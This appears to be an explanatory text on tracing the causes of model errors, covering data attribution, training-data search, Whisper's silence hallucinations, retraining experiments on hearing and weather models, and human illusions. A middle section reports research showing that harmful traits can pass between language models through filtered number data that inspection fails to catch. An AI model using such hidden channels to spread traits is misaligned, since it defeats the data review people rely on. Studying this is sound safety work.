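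Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, removed random sets of 1% of the training examples. For a small image classifier, existing methods scored about 0.25 and MAGIC scored 0.96. For Gemma-2B, a language model that they fine-tuned to follow instructions, existing methods did no better than guessing and MAGIC scored 0.97. MAGIC achieves these scores by working backwards through every step of training to calculate the exact influence function.

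MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each output you want to explain, and each pass takes about as much compute as training the model. Chen and colleagues reduce the number of passes by analysing combinations of outputs, with some loss of accuracy. Ilyas and Engstrom held the random elements of training fixed, so their scores describe how one particular model would have changed. With a different seed, the same examples might matter less. A diagnosis usually involves removing a targeted group, such as every example that mentions a goblin. This may change the model more than removing a random 1% of examples would, and linear predictions are less reliable for large changes.

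Finding the source of a specific fact is a different task, and standard methods can fail at it even when the source is obvious to a reader. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a language model invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, which it could have learned only from the documents they supplied. With one document per fact, a method called TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, fewer than 10% of the documents in its top 50 were correct. When the researchers added irrelevant documents worded like the test questions, TRAK found almost none of the right ones. Simple word matching did well throughout because the function names were distinctive.

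The problem arose partly because the methods averaged over whole documents, although only a few words in each contained the fact. The usual loss also gives little weight to words that the model has learned well. If the model gives a word a probability p, the gradient contains a factor of 1 − p, so a word predicted with 99% confidence counts for a hundredth of what it otherwise would. Removing the factor and counting only the highest-scoring words raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points.

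The gradient methods are even less reliable for rewards. Nautiyal tested several on the "QZXBT" habit, and they picked out the responsible training steps more than four times as often as chance. But ranking the steps by gradient size, with no information about the habit, did about as well. When Nautiyal looked for the responsible kind of answer within a step, the results varied between seeds, and even between two sets of answers from the same trained model. OpenAI's simpler comparison of rewards for answers to the same task was probably a better starting point than these methods would have been.

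### Searching the training text

If the training data is public, you can also search it for passages from the model's output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) introduced a tool that does this for the trillions of tokens used to train the OLMo models. It looks for the longest stretches of an output that appear word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them.

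A match shows that the model could have learned the words from a document, but not that it did. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) makes the same distinction between overlap in wording and causal influence. A common phrase may match thousands of documents, and removing any one of them would change nothing. Exact matching also fails when someone has altered the text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace worked well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contained a changed name, but did much worse than another method on snippets longer than 15 tokens.

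Text search is therefore most useful for errors with unusual wording. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy," for example, sounds like a laboratory technique but means nothing. By April 2025 it had appeared in 22 papers listed on Google Scholar. Gizmodo reports that the website Retraction Watch traced it to a 1959 paper on bacterial cell walls, printed in two columns. "Vegetative" stood in one column next to "electron" in the other, and software that read straight across the page would have joined them.

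Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, found this fault in the digitised text of two papers from the 1950s. They also suggest that the phrase arose separately in two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, so misreading it would turn "scanning electron microscopy", a real technique, into "vegetative electron microscopy".

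To find out which language models had learned the nonsense phrase, Snoswell and colleagues gave them snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, but the earlier GPT-2 and BERT didn't. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still had the error. From what they knew of each model's training data, the researchers concluded that the most likely source was Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages.

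The scanning fault and the models' completions are direct observations, while the translation error and the role of Common Crawl are inferences. GPT-3 was also more than 100 times the size of GPT-2, so it may simply have memorised more rare phrases. Finding the faulty text in GPT-3's training data but not in GPT-2's would strengthen the case for Common Crawl. Training a model without that text would test it directly.

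The phrase is still much better evidence of its source than most errors, because a model would be very unlikely to invent it. In this respect it resembles the under-trained tokens that expose a mismatch between a tokeniser and a model's training text. But if the translation explanation is right, two unrelated accidents produced the same three words. The Iranian papers also came out before GPT-3, so the phrase alone doesn't prove that an AI model wrote a paper.

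### Video captions in the silence

The words a speech recogniser outputs when there is no speech can also be evidence about its training data. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on 301,317 recordings without speech. It output words for 40.3% of them. About 35% of these outputs were either "thank you" or "thanks for watching", and another 0.46%, roughly 560, were "subtitles by the amara org community".

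Barański and colleagues attribute these phrases to training on video transcripts. "Thank you" is weak evidence because people say it everywhere. The subtitle credit is much stronger evidence because people write it in captions and hardly ever say it aloud. Some of Whisper's training transcripts almost certainly came from captions. A further inference is that the credits appeared over music or silence at the end of videos, so Whisper learned to connect the two. Barański and colleagues couldn't check this because they didn't have the training data.

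The captions may explain which words Whisper produces, but not why it produces any text at all. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, attributes this to the part of the model that produces text, which works like a language model guided by sound and generates likely sentences when the sound contains no useful information. *Swedish Whispers; Leveraging a Massive Speech Corpus for Swedish Speech Recognition* (2025) mentions another hypothesis, that the training data had too few silent recordings with empty transcripts. The two explanations are compatible, because a model that has rarely seen an empty transcript is less likely to produce one.

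Experiments with extra training support the idea that the data matters, but they also show how a partial fix can mislead. A version of Whisper further trained by its developers on Malay speech and on recordings without speech wrote words on 16.7% of Zolkepli's silent clips, compared with 61.9% for Whisper large-v3. But it had become less likely to write anything, even when someone was speaking. It recognised only 41.1% of the stock phrases when someone really said them, compared with 69.8% for its base model.

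Zolkepli therefore collected 40,891 of these phrases in 100 languages and generated recordings of synthetic voices saying them. He trained 33 pairs of models. Both models in each pair learned from non-speech audio, but only one also learned from these recordings. In 31 pairs, the model trained with the recordings wrote fewer false words for real audio without voices, and in 32 it recognized the phrases better. The best model wrote words for only one of the 42 silent clips, down from 26.

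This is good evidence that new examples can correct the fault, but weaker evidence of what originally caused it. To test the caption explanation, you could train two recognisers on the same videos, but delete the subtitle credits from one set of transcripts. If the captions determine only which words a recogniser writes during silence, and not whether it writes any, the one trained without the credits should still write something during silence, but not the credits.

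Zolkepli also argues that smaller models trained on Whisper's transcripts can invent sentences for silent audio, even though their training data contains no examples of this error. Developers usually filter out the invented sentences before training, which leaves few examples of silence with the correct, empty transcript. Zolkepli didn't train such a model to test his argument.

### Traits that leave no visible trace

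*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence that a language model can pick up a trait from data that doesn't mention it. The researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained something other than numbers and trained a "student" on the rest. The student started as a copy of the same model, without the owl instruction. After training, it was much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

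The work appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), when a teacher model had a favourite animal or tree, its students named it more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of teachers without a favourite. Harmful behaviour passed through numbers in the same way, even after Cloud and colleagues filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666. They read many of the examples and used language models to look for the hidden trait, but neither method reliably found it.

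The explanation depends on the shared starting point. A teacher's quirk is a small shift of its parameters in some direction. When a student with the same original parameters learns to imitate the teacher, even on an unrelated task, its own parameters tend to shift partly in that direction. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, write the change in the squared distance between student and teacher as

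|s|² − 2 × s · t

where s is the student's first step and t is the teacher's shift. Suppose the teacher's shift has length 1, and the student takes a step of length 0.1 that takes it 0.02 along the teacher's direction. The result is 0.01 − 0.04, or −0.03, so the student has moved closer to the teacher, although most of its step went in other directions. Cloud and colleagues proved that one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student toward the teacher if both started from the same parameters.

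In their experiments, the trait generally didn't pass between unrelated models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that it sometimes can, but usually much more weakly. They used small Pythia models that differed in their random starting parameters, the order of their training data, or both. The table shows how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than every comparison student did, and how much the probability of naming it typically rose among those students.

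| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

The strength of the effect also depends on the training method and the test instructions. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect when they used LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to a model, but not when they trained all the model's parameters. The effect also largely disappeared when the opening instructions in the test differed from those in training. With matching instructions, a student mentioned wolves in up to 50% of its answers, but with no instructions in the test, it did so in only about 13%, compared with 9% before training.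 Tang and colleagues did find the effect when training all the parameters of a small Pythia model, so it can occur without LoRA, but it may be fragile in practice.

A teacher model can also pass a preference to student models through numbers it produces in an image task. Hatami and colleagues trained vision-language models as teachers to prefer one animal, then had them count shapes in pictures and write numbers in a range that depended on the count. Students trained only on these numbers chose their teacher's preferred animal up to about 10 percentage points more often than comparison students did. They also explained their choices in words more like the teacher's.

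The numbers differ from ordinary ones, but the differences don't identify an animal. Tang and colleagues generated new lists at random, keeping only the frequency of each number in the teacher's lists. These lists still produced 40–92% of the original effect in Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo models. Someone comparing the teacher's lists with those from an unbiased teacher could therefore notice that some numbers were too common, but wouldn't learn that a preference for elephants was the cause.

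Reading or searching the training data would therefore miss this kind of cause. Influence scores could in principle detect it, because they don't require the text to look relevant, but the effect may be spread thinly over thousands of lists. Records of which model produced the data would help more. You could then replace the data with output from a teacher that lacks the trait, or train an unrelated model on the same data. If the trait appears only in students that share the teacher's starting point, the cause is more likely to be a hidden signal than the visible content.

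The same problem could affect OpenAI's fix for the goblin habit. Filtering out examples with creature words removes the visible signs of the habit, but the remaining examples may come from models that had the habit and shared a starting point with the model in training. OpenAI could check by training one copy of the model on the filtered answers and another on answers to the same questions from a model that never received the Nerdy reward.

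## Training again with a different sensor or different data

Retraining a model with one thing changed is the most direct way to test what caused a mistake. Existing hospitals and models differ in many ways, but if you train both models yourself and change only the scanner, any difference in their mistakes is due to either the scanner or chance.

Retraining with a new sensor also tests something different from swapping the sensor on a finished model. A speech recogniser that fails with a new microphone may fail only because its training data had no recordings from that microphone. If a recogniser trained on such recordings still fails, the microphone is probably losing information that the task needs.

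For a fair comparison, the architecture, objective, stopping rule and test must stay the same. The amount of training data must too, even when you remove examples. Alavilli and McDermott (2026) found in *From sound to source* that networks trained on larger datasets recognised everyday sounds more like people do, so a smaller dataset could change a model's errors whatever you removed from it. Each version needs to be trained with several random seeds, and each run should usually start from scratch, because a model that is already trained may have learned what you want to remove.

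### A pitch network with a different ear

Hearing researchers have long disagreed about how much of human pitch perception the ear explains. A note with a pitch of 200 Hz usually contains a vibration at 200 Hz, called the fundamental, and others at multiples of it, such as 400, 600 and 800 Hz. All of these vibrations are harmonics, and they are numbered upwards from the fundamental. People notice much smaller changes in pitch when a sound contains low-numbered harmonics than when it contains only high-numbered ones.

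The traditional explanation is a limit of the sensor, the cochlea, which is the part of the inner ear that turns sound into nerve signals. It works like a row of filters, each responding to a band of frequencies. Low-numbered harmonics fall into separate filters, while high-numbered ones share filters and blur together. Researchers can test this explanation by training a network with a redesigned simulated cochlea, an experiment they can't run on people.

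Saddler, Gonzalez and McDermott (2021), in *Deep neural network models reveal interplay of peripheral coding and stimulus statistics*, trained networks to identify the fundamental frequency of 50-millisecond clips of speech and musical instruments. The clips had background noise and first passed through a detailed simulation of the ear. The researchers trained 400 architectures and kept the ten that did best on new clips. The training data included none of the artificial tones that laboratories use to study pitch, yet the networks' results in five classic experiments were broadly similar to people's. The researchers then retrained the same ten architectures for each change to the simulated ear or the training sounds.

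Nerve fibres in the ear fire in step with a sound's vibrations, but only up to a limit, which researchers usually presume to be about 3,000 Hz in people. When Saddler and colleagues lowered the limit to 1,000, 320 or 50 Hz, the networks needed larger differences to tell two pitches apart. They also got worse at telling loud tones apart, which people don't. Raising the limit to 6,000 or 9,000 Hz made little difference.

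With a limit of 50 Hz, the networks had to rely almost entirely on which fibres were active. The simulated ear had only 100 fibres, which could have been the problem. Saddler and colleagues gave these networks 1,000 fibres, but the results improved only modestly.

The width of the filters mattered much less. With normal filters, the smallest pitch difference the networks could reliably detect was 0.32% at best. Filters half as wide improved this to 0.27%, and filters twice as wide had no significant effect. Saddler and colleagues also built a simulated ear that separated all harmonics equally well. If blurring causes the weakness with high-numbered harmonics, this ear should have removed it. But the networks still went from good to poor at around the sixth harmonic, as they did with normal filters.

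There are two reasons to be careful with this result. The networks gave their answers in steps of 0.36%, so thresholds of about 0.3% may be close to the lowest measurable. This could hide some of the benefit of narrower filters, but not much harm from wider ones. Saddler and colleagues had also chosen the ten architectures for their performance with a normal ear, which might have put the altered ears at a disadvantage. They checked this for the wider filters and found that the networks were no less accurate on new speech and music.

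### The same ear with different sounds

Saddler and colleagues next kept the normal ear and changed the training sounds. Speech and music have more energy at low frequencies than at high ones, so training on them exposes a network more to low-numbered harmonics.

| Training sounds | How well the networks judged pitch afterwards |
|---|---|
| Speech and music | Well from low-numbered harmonics, poorly from high-numbered ones |
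| The same, with low frequencies filtered out | Harmonic number mattered much less |
| The same, with high frequencies filtered out | Harmonic number mattered more |
| Artificial tones with the natural balance of frequencies | Much as after training on speech and music |
| Artificial tones with the opposite balance | Poorly from low-numbered harmonics, well from high-numbered ones |

The artificial tones show that the human pattern came from how the sounds' energy was typically spread over the frequencies. The tones had no words or melodies and matched speech and music only in this spread, yet training on them produced the same pattern. Training on tones with the opposite balance of energy reversed the pattern, and the correlation with human results was then −0.98.

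So a weakness that many researchers had attributed to the sensor came largely from the data, at least in these networks. The best evidence is the last row of the table, where networks with the normal ear still judged pitch well from high-numbered harmonics. The ear must have passed on the necessary information, which the networks trained on speech and music had not learned to use. Likewise, if changing only the training data removes an error in a model that uses a camera or scanner, the sensor was not losing what the model needed.

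These experiments don't show what share of the pattern is due to the ear. Doubling the width of a filter and reversing the balance of frequencies aren't comparable in size, and a larger change to the ear might have had a larger effect. Saddler and colleagues also changed the ear and the sounds mostly in separate experiments, so there is little evidence on whether the effect of one depends on the other. For example, narrow filters might matter more to a network trained on high-pitched sounds.

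Background noise also explained the missing fundamental, an effect in which people still hear the same pitch when the fundamental is removed from a note. Networks trained in noise showed the same effect, and could detect pitch differences of less than 1% even when the lowest harmonic present was the fifth. The performance of networks trained without noise fell sharply once the first two harmonics were gone. In a noisy place, any one harmonic may be inaudible, so it helps to learn from several, whereas in silence the lowest ones are always there.

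### From the network to people

*Questions and controversies surrounding the perception and neural coding of pitch*, a review by Oxenham (2023), points out that the result on filter widths conflicts with evidence from real ears. Hearing loss often widens the cochlea's filters, and people with wider filters hear pitch less well, as do animal species with naturally wider filters. Oxenham suggests that the networks may not have needed narrow filters because they had complete access to the timing of every simulated nerve fibre. The brain's access may be much poorer. People can judge pitch accurately even when all the separate harmonics are above 8,000 Hz, where timing is probably of little use.

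Retraining experiments can show one way a system could acquire a human-like ability, but they don't prove that people acquire it in the same way. Saddler and colleagues showed that a system can get human-like pitch perception from precise timing and natural sounds, but a brain that makes less use of timing might depend more on the filters. Repeating the filter experiment with networks that have only coarse timing would test Oxenham's suggestion. If it is right, wider filters should then impair pitch perception more. He also notes that the pitch tests covered fundamental frequencies from 100 to 300 Hz, less than two of the more than seven octaves used in music.

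The simulated ear is another source of doubt, because its designers had validated it mainly against recordings from cats and it gave the networks firing rates instead of individual nerve impulses. Saddler and colleagues also let the networks learn their own filters from the raw sound. The learned filters differed from those in the ear, and the networks became clearly less like people in two of the five experiments. A simplified sensor can therefore change the errors you are trying to explain, even if the model does its task well.

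### Rooms without echoes

The same laboratory used this approach to study how people locate sounds. In *Deep neural network models of sound localization reveal how perception is adapted*, Francl and McDermott (2022) trained networks in simulated rooms, with simulated ears on a simulated head. According to MIT News' *Where did that sound come from?*, they tried about 1,500 architectures and kept ten.

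Francl and McDermott's 2020 preprint describes retraining the networks in three unnatural worlds: one without echoes, one without background noise, and one where every sound was an artificial burst with a narrow range of frequencies. In each case, the networks behaved less like people than those trained in the natural world did. They were also worse at locating sounds recorded in a real conference room.

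The clearest result concerns the precedence effect. If two clicks come from different places in quick succession, people hear one click, at the place of the first. Researchers had long suspected that this is an adaptation to echoes, which arrive late and from misleading directions. Networks trained with echoes showed the effect, and networks trained without them didn't show it at all. Training in the other two unnatural worlds left the effect largely intact, so not just any unnatural training removes it. Removing the noise most affected how much the networks benefited from a wider range of frequencies.

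Francl and McDermott also changed their networks' ears, both with and without retraining. The folds of the outer ear alter a sound depending on its direction, and they do so differently in each person. When trained networks received sound through another person's ears, they generally could no longer tell how high up a sound came from, although they judged left and right almost as well as before. People make similar errors when researchers put moulds in their ears. The networks made these errors because they had not been trained with the new ears. To test what the ears contribute, Francl and McDermott trained a network from scratch with two bare microphones as far apart as the ears. Even after this training, it located sounds less accurately than the networks with ears, so the ears must provide useful information.

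The distinction is useful in designing cochlear implants, which stimulate the auditory nerve electrically. Someone who gets an implant as an adult learned to hear through a normal ear, while a child may learn with the implant. *A deep learning framework for understanding cochlear implants* describes networks trained on either kind of input, so researchers can study the two situations separately.

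Later work by the same group shows that the importance of a sensor's limits depends on the task. Saddler and McDermott (2024), in *Models optimized for real-world tasks reveal the task-dependent necessity of precise temporal coding*, lowered the ear's timing limit again, for three tasks:

| Task | Effect of lowering the limit from 3,000 to 50 Hz | Limit that gave the most human-like behaviour |
|---|---|---|
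| Locating sounds | Average error grew by 6.4 degrees | 1,000 Hz |
| Recognising voices | Accuracy fell by 10.5 points | 320, 1,000 and 3,000 Hz did about equally well |
| Recognising words | Accuracy fell by 2.1 points | 320, 1,000 and 3,000 Hz did about equally well |

The same fault would therefore be obvious in a system that identifies speakers but easy to miss in one that transcribes speech. In locating sounds, models matched people best when their timing limit was well below the ear's own. Saddler and McDermott note that some cells further along the auditory pathway respond with less precise timing above 1,000 Hz. A machine's effective limit may likewise come from the processing after the sensor.

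### Scenes without depth

An older experiment on vision used much simpler networks. The light that reaches the eye from a surface depends on two things:

light reaching the eye = illumination × reflectance

The light that reaches the eye from a surface depends on both the surface's reflectance and the illumination, so it doesn't determine the reflectance by itself. If both are expressed as fractions of their maximum, a value of 0.35 could come from a pale surface that reflects 70% of the light in a half-lit room, or from a darker one that reflects 35% in full light. Corney and Lotto (2007), in *What Are Lightness Illusions and Why Do We See Them?*, trained 50 networks to estimate the reflectance at the centre of artificial scenes made of overlapping discs under uneven light, with statistics similar to those of natural images.

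The networks were usually about right, but they made systematic errors on some figures. They overestimated the reflectance of a mid-grey patch by 0.36 on the darkest background and underestimated it by 0.17 on the lightest. People also see such a patch as lighter on a dark background and darker on a light one, and the dark background has the larger effect for them too.

The networks also reproduced White's illusion, which is harder to explain. In this illusion, identical grey patches lie on black and white stripes. People see the patches on white stripes as darker, even though those patches border mainly on black and so should look lighter by the rule above.

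In a fifth of the training scenes, a second layer with its own lighting stood in front of the first, as when you look at a garden through branches. When Corney and Lotto trained networks without this layer, White's illusion disappeared and the ordinary contrast errors remained. They conclude that the networks trained with the layer had learned to ignore surfaces at a different depth from the patch, because such surfaces give no information about the light falling on it.

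The experiment shows that the second layer mattered, but depth may not be the reason. The layer was made of horizontal and vertical strips, and White's figure is also made of stripes. Removing the layer removed the strips, the depth and the separate lighting together. Training networks on strips under the same light as the rest of the scene would help separate these explanations. The evidence is also thin, because Corney and Lotto mention this comparison only as unpublished data.

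The researchers did more to rule out the learning method as the cause of the errors. Networks with one to 50 hidden units were about equally accurate, and a quite different method gave similar results in preliminary tests. None of the networks had a simulated eye, so these errors can arise without one. Theories of human illusions would need to address whether the human versions arise in the same way.

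### Weather models that never saw a strong storm

The method works outside perception too. AI weather models learn from decades of past weather, and they tend to underestimate the intensity of the strongest tropical cyclones. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model forecasts such storms when its training data contain none. They trained FourCastNet on five versions of the weather data from 1979 to 2015, with five random starting points for each, and tested all 25 models on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

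| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, all strong storms kept | About the same |
| No storms of Category 3 to 5 anywhere | Far too weak |
| No such storms in the western Pacific | Much better for Pacific storms than with none anywhere |
| No such storms in the North Atlantic | Much better for Atlantic storms than with none anywhere |

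The second row is the control for the amount of data. To remove the storms, Sun and colleagues had to remove the whole world's weather at each moment when one was present, about a quarter of the training set in total. Removing a random quarter with the same balance of seasons did no harm, so the damage came from losing the storms.

Training without strong storms severely degraded forecasts of Hurricane Lee, which strengthened extremely fast in 2023. Nearly all forecasts by the models in the first two rows reached Category 5, while every forecast by the models trained without such storms had Lee weakening at first. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in the training data, these models tended to weaken it toward strengths found in that data. They forecast ordinary weather as well as the other models did, so the usual scores would not have revealed the problem.

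The models trained without strong storms in one ocean basin did surprisingly well there. They forecast that all the storms in the basin would strengthen, and many reached Category 5. For three of 13 Pacific storms, the models trained without strong Pacific storms did about as well as those trained on all the data. They had learned from strong storms elsewhere, even though the data indirectly indicated where on the globe each storm was.

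All the models were trained on storms outside the tropics with air pressure as low as in a Category 5 cyclone, but these storms work differently, and they didn't help. Finding a gap in training data therefore requires checking whether the data include events that behave like the ones being predicted, not just whether an extreme value occurs somewhere. A gap in one region may also be harmless if data from another region fill it.

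Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to have the same weakness, but they tested only FourCastNet, partly because newer models take much more computing power to train. Even so, each of the 25 versions took about seven days to train on four GPUs, or about 700 GPU-days in all. They couldn't save time by adapting an existing model, because it would already have learned from the storms. Almost no one except the developers of the largest language models can run an experiment like this on them, so other researchers usually have to use smaller models and hope that the result carries over.

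At least one learned weather model can go beyond its training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, which generates realistic rainstorms. Trained without the most extreme storms, it still produced many in the missing range. This doesn't contradict Sun and colleagues, because generating a plausible rainstorm is a different task from forecasting a particular cyclone. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluates three newer forecasting models on 178 tropical cyclones and finds that those in operational use improve on conventional forecasts in several respects. But it compares finished models, so it doesn't show how they would perform if their training data had contained no strong storms.

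The first row of the table also shows why a successful retraining experiment doesn't explain every case of the same error. FourCastNet underestimated Category 5 storms even when trained on the full dataset, which included storms of similar strength, so missing examples can't be the cause in that model, although they are enough to produce the error. Sun and colleagues mention two other possible causes, which are that strong storms are too rare in the data for the model to learn them well and that such models blur fine detail. To test the first, you could train versions on a quarter, half and all of the strong storms, keeping the total amount of data the same, and see whether the underestimate shrinks as the number of strong storms grows.

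## What human illusions reveal about sense organs and experience

Corney and Lotto's networks had no simulated eye, yet they misjudged grey patches much as people do. When nearly everyone misjudges a figure in the same direction, psychologists similarly have to work out whether the cause lies in the light, the eye, the nerves behind it, or the assumptions that people's vision relies on. The cause is rarely a defect in the eye, because people with healthy eyes make these errors too.

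### Where an illusion can arise

Gregory (1997), in *Knowledge in perception and illusion*, limits the word "illusion" to systematic differences between what people perceive and what they would find with simple instruments such as rulers, light meters and clocks. He separates errors in optics, errors in nerve signals, and errors from misapplied knowledge, which he divides into general rules and knowledge of particular objects. Each can distort what people perceive:

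| Where the error arises | Example | Gregory's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Light on its way to the eye | A spoon looks bent in water | The water changes the direction of the light |
| Nerve signals | In the Café wall figure, straight rows of dark and light tiles look like long wedges | Contrast between neighbouring tiles disturbs the signals in the retina, the light-sensitive layer of the eye |
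| General rules about scenes | In the Müller-Lyer figure, fins at the ends of a line change its apparent length | The fins resemble corners seen in perspective and trigger a correction for distance |
| Knowledge of objects | Of two objects with the same weight, the smaller feels heavier | The muscles prepare for the larger one to weigh more |

The light receptors in the eye can also produce illusions. Gregory attributes the after-image of a bright lamp almost entirely to a temporary loss of pigment in the part of the retina that the light struck.

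Changing a figure and checking whether its illusion persists can help identify the illusion's cause. The Café wall distortion disappears when the "mortar" between the tiles is brighter than the light tiles or darker than the dark ones. Since the figure also has no depth cues, Gregory attributes the effect to nerve signals. He reports that the Müller-Lyer illusion, by contrast, disappears when people see the figure in depth, as real corners.

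A hollow mask can be used to measure roughly how strongly people assume that faces bulge outwards. From a distance, people see the inside of the mask as a normal face bulging towards them, although their two eyes provide good evidence that it is hollow. The mask looks hollow only when they come within about a metre. The illusion is weaker when the mask is upside down, which suggests that familiarity with upright faces contributes to it.

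Wenderoth (1992), in *Perceptual illusions*, criticised an earlier version of this classification as premature. Many illusions had no accepted explanation, so anyone who sorted them by cause had to assume a theory first. Gregory calls his own scheme tentative and concedes that hardly any tests can decide which class an illusion belongs to. The scheme is therefore more useful as hypotheses than as findings.

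### Good guesses from noisy signals

Drivers tend to speed up in fog, perhaps because fog lowers contrast and low-contrast patterns seem to move more slowly. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, explain this illusion without assuming a fault in the visual system. They assume that the visual system's measurements of motion are noisy and that slow movements are more common than fast ones, so the best guess lies between the measurement and zero.

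In the simplest version, movement is along a line and both the noise and the expectation follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution). The expectation, called the prior, describes how likely each speed is before you look, and here it is centred on zero. Let s be the variance of the sensory noise and t the variance of the prior. The best guess weights each source by the inverse of its variance, which gives

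estimated speed = measured speed × t / (t + s)

The formula gives these results for a measured speed of 10. The last column shows the standard deviation of the estimates if the same movement were repeated many times.

| Variance of the prior (t) | Variance of the noise (s) | Estimated speed | Variation between repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

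Fog lowers contrast, which causes the change from the first row to the second. In the model of Weiss and colleagues, halving the contrast makes s four times as large, so the estimate drops from 8 to 5. This is a large error for a fast object, but if speeds in the world really have a variance of 16, correcting the raw measurements in the second row reduces their average squared error from 16 to 8.

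The same two assumptions also account for errors of direction. When a narrow, faint rhombus moves horizontally, people see it move diagonally, but they judge the direction of a fat or high-contrast rhombus roughly correctly. A straight edge seen through a small opening gives little information about movement along its own length, so several movements fit the signals, and the slowest is diagonal. The full model reproduced this pattern with one adjustable number, the ratio of the noise to the width of the prior. Weiss and colleagues varied this number a hundredfold, and no value made the model's estimates more accurate for narrow rhombuses than for fat ones.

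However, they had no direct evidence that slow movements are more common or that the noise follows a bell curve. They also adjusted the ratio by hand for each experiment, and the simple model didn't exactly match how perceived speed falls with contrast. The results show that a sensible guesser could make these errors, but not that people make them for this reason.

### A noisier sensor or a stronger expectation

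The last two rows of the table give the same estimate of 5, one because the measurements are noisier and the other because the expectation of slow movement is stronger. Someone who knew only that a person sees a speed of 10 as 5 couldn't tell which was the cause.

The two cases differ in how consistent the person's judgements are. Suppose each person must judge which of two equally faint patterns is faster, one moving at 10 and the other at 14. Each person's estimates of the two speeds differ by 2 on average. The person with noisy measurements would choose correctly about 76% of the time. The person with the strong expectation would do so about 92% of the time, because that person's estimates vary less.

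*Noise characteristics and prior expectations in human visual speed perception* (Stocker and Simoncelli, 2006) uses this idea to estimate both the noise and the prior from people's choices. Five people repeatedly watched two moving patterns and chose the faster one, over a wide range of speeds and contrasts. For all five, the noise fell as contrast rose, and the prior was highest at the slowest speed tested. But the prior fell much more gradually at high speeds than a bell curve does, and models with a bell-shaped prior fitted clearly worse. The formula above is therefore useful for illustrating the idea, but it doesn't describe real observers well.

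The "noise" in such a model includes random variation in the light and in nerve cells at any stage from the retina to the estimate. Even successfully separating noise from expectation therefore doesn't show how good a person's retina is.

The separation also depends on the model being right, which Rideaux and Welchman (2020) tested in *But Still It Moves*. If people rely on an expectation that things move slowly whenever they are unsure, then anything that makes them less sure should make movement look slower. Eight volunteers judged patterns that were either faint or variable in speed. Their judgements were less consistent for the variable patterns, so those should have looked even slower than the faint ones. Instead, the faint patterns looked slower, and judgements of the variable ones showed no significant bias.

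Rideaux and Welchman propose that people have learned a link between contrast and speed. When you move a small window across a photograph, the brightness inside it changes more at higher speeds, so low contrast over time is a sign of slow movement. A network they trained on moving photographs, with all speeds equally common, also judged faint patterns to be slower. When they reversed the link in the training images, the network judged faint patterns to be faster. The illusion would then still come from experience, but with how images change rather than with how fast things usually move. The human experiment was small, though, and people may respond differently to a speed that actually varies than to one they can't measure well.

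Low contrast might also weaken the speed signal itself. Yu, Kemp and Domini (2026), in *Does contrast modulate estimation noise in visual speed perception?*, paired patterns of high and low contrast and adjusted the speed of one. They argue that if contrast affected only the noise, it shouldn't matter which pattern they adjusted. But people needed a larger change to notice a difference when the faint pattern changed speed. This result doesn't clearly rule out an expectation of slowness, because the formula above also predicts it. With the values in the first two rows of the table, the formula multiplies a change in the clear pattern's speed by 0.8 and a change in the faint pattern's by only 0.5.

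### The Hermann grid

For decades, the Hermann grid was the standard example of an illusion that reveals the wiring of the eye. It consists of black squares separated by white lines. Faint grey spots appear where the lines cross, except at the crossing you are looking at.

In 1960, the neurophysiologist Günter Baumgartner explained the spots using a property of many nerve cells in the retina. Each cell responds to a small area. Light in the centre of that area increases the cell's activity, and light in the surrounding ring reduces it. White streets run through the ring in four directions at a crossing but only two along a street, so the cell is less active at a crossing and the crossing looks darker. Suppose a cell's response is the light in the centre minus half the average light in the ring. If the ring is 60% white at a crossing and 35% white along a street, the responses are 0.70 and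 0.825. Baumgartner's explanation also accounts for the missing spot. Cells that serve the centre of gaze respond to much smaller areas, whose centre and ring can both fit inside a street, so a crossing doesn't change their response.

János Geier and colleagues tested this in 2008 by making the edges of the streets slightly wavy. The amount of white around each crossing hardly changes, so the retinal cells should respond almost as before and the spots should remain, but they disappear. Peter Schiller and Christina Carvey had already pointed out that the illusion survives large changes in the size of the grid, although the areas that retinal cells respond to stay the same size. They suggested that the illusion arises in the visual cortex, where many cells respond to edges at particular angles.

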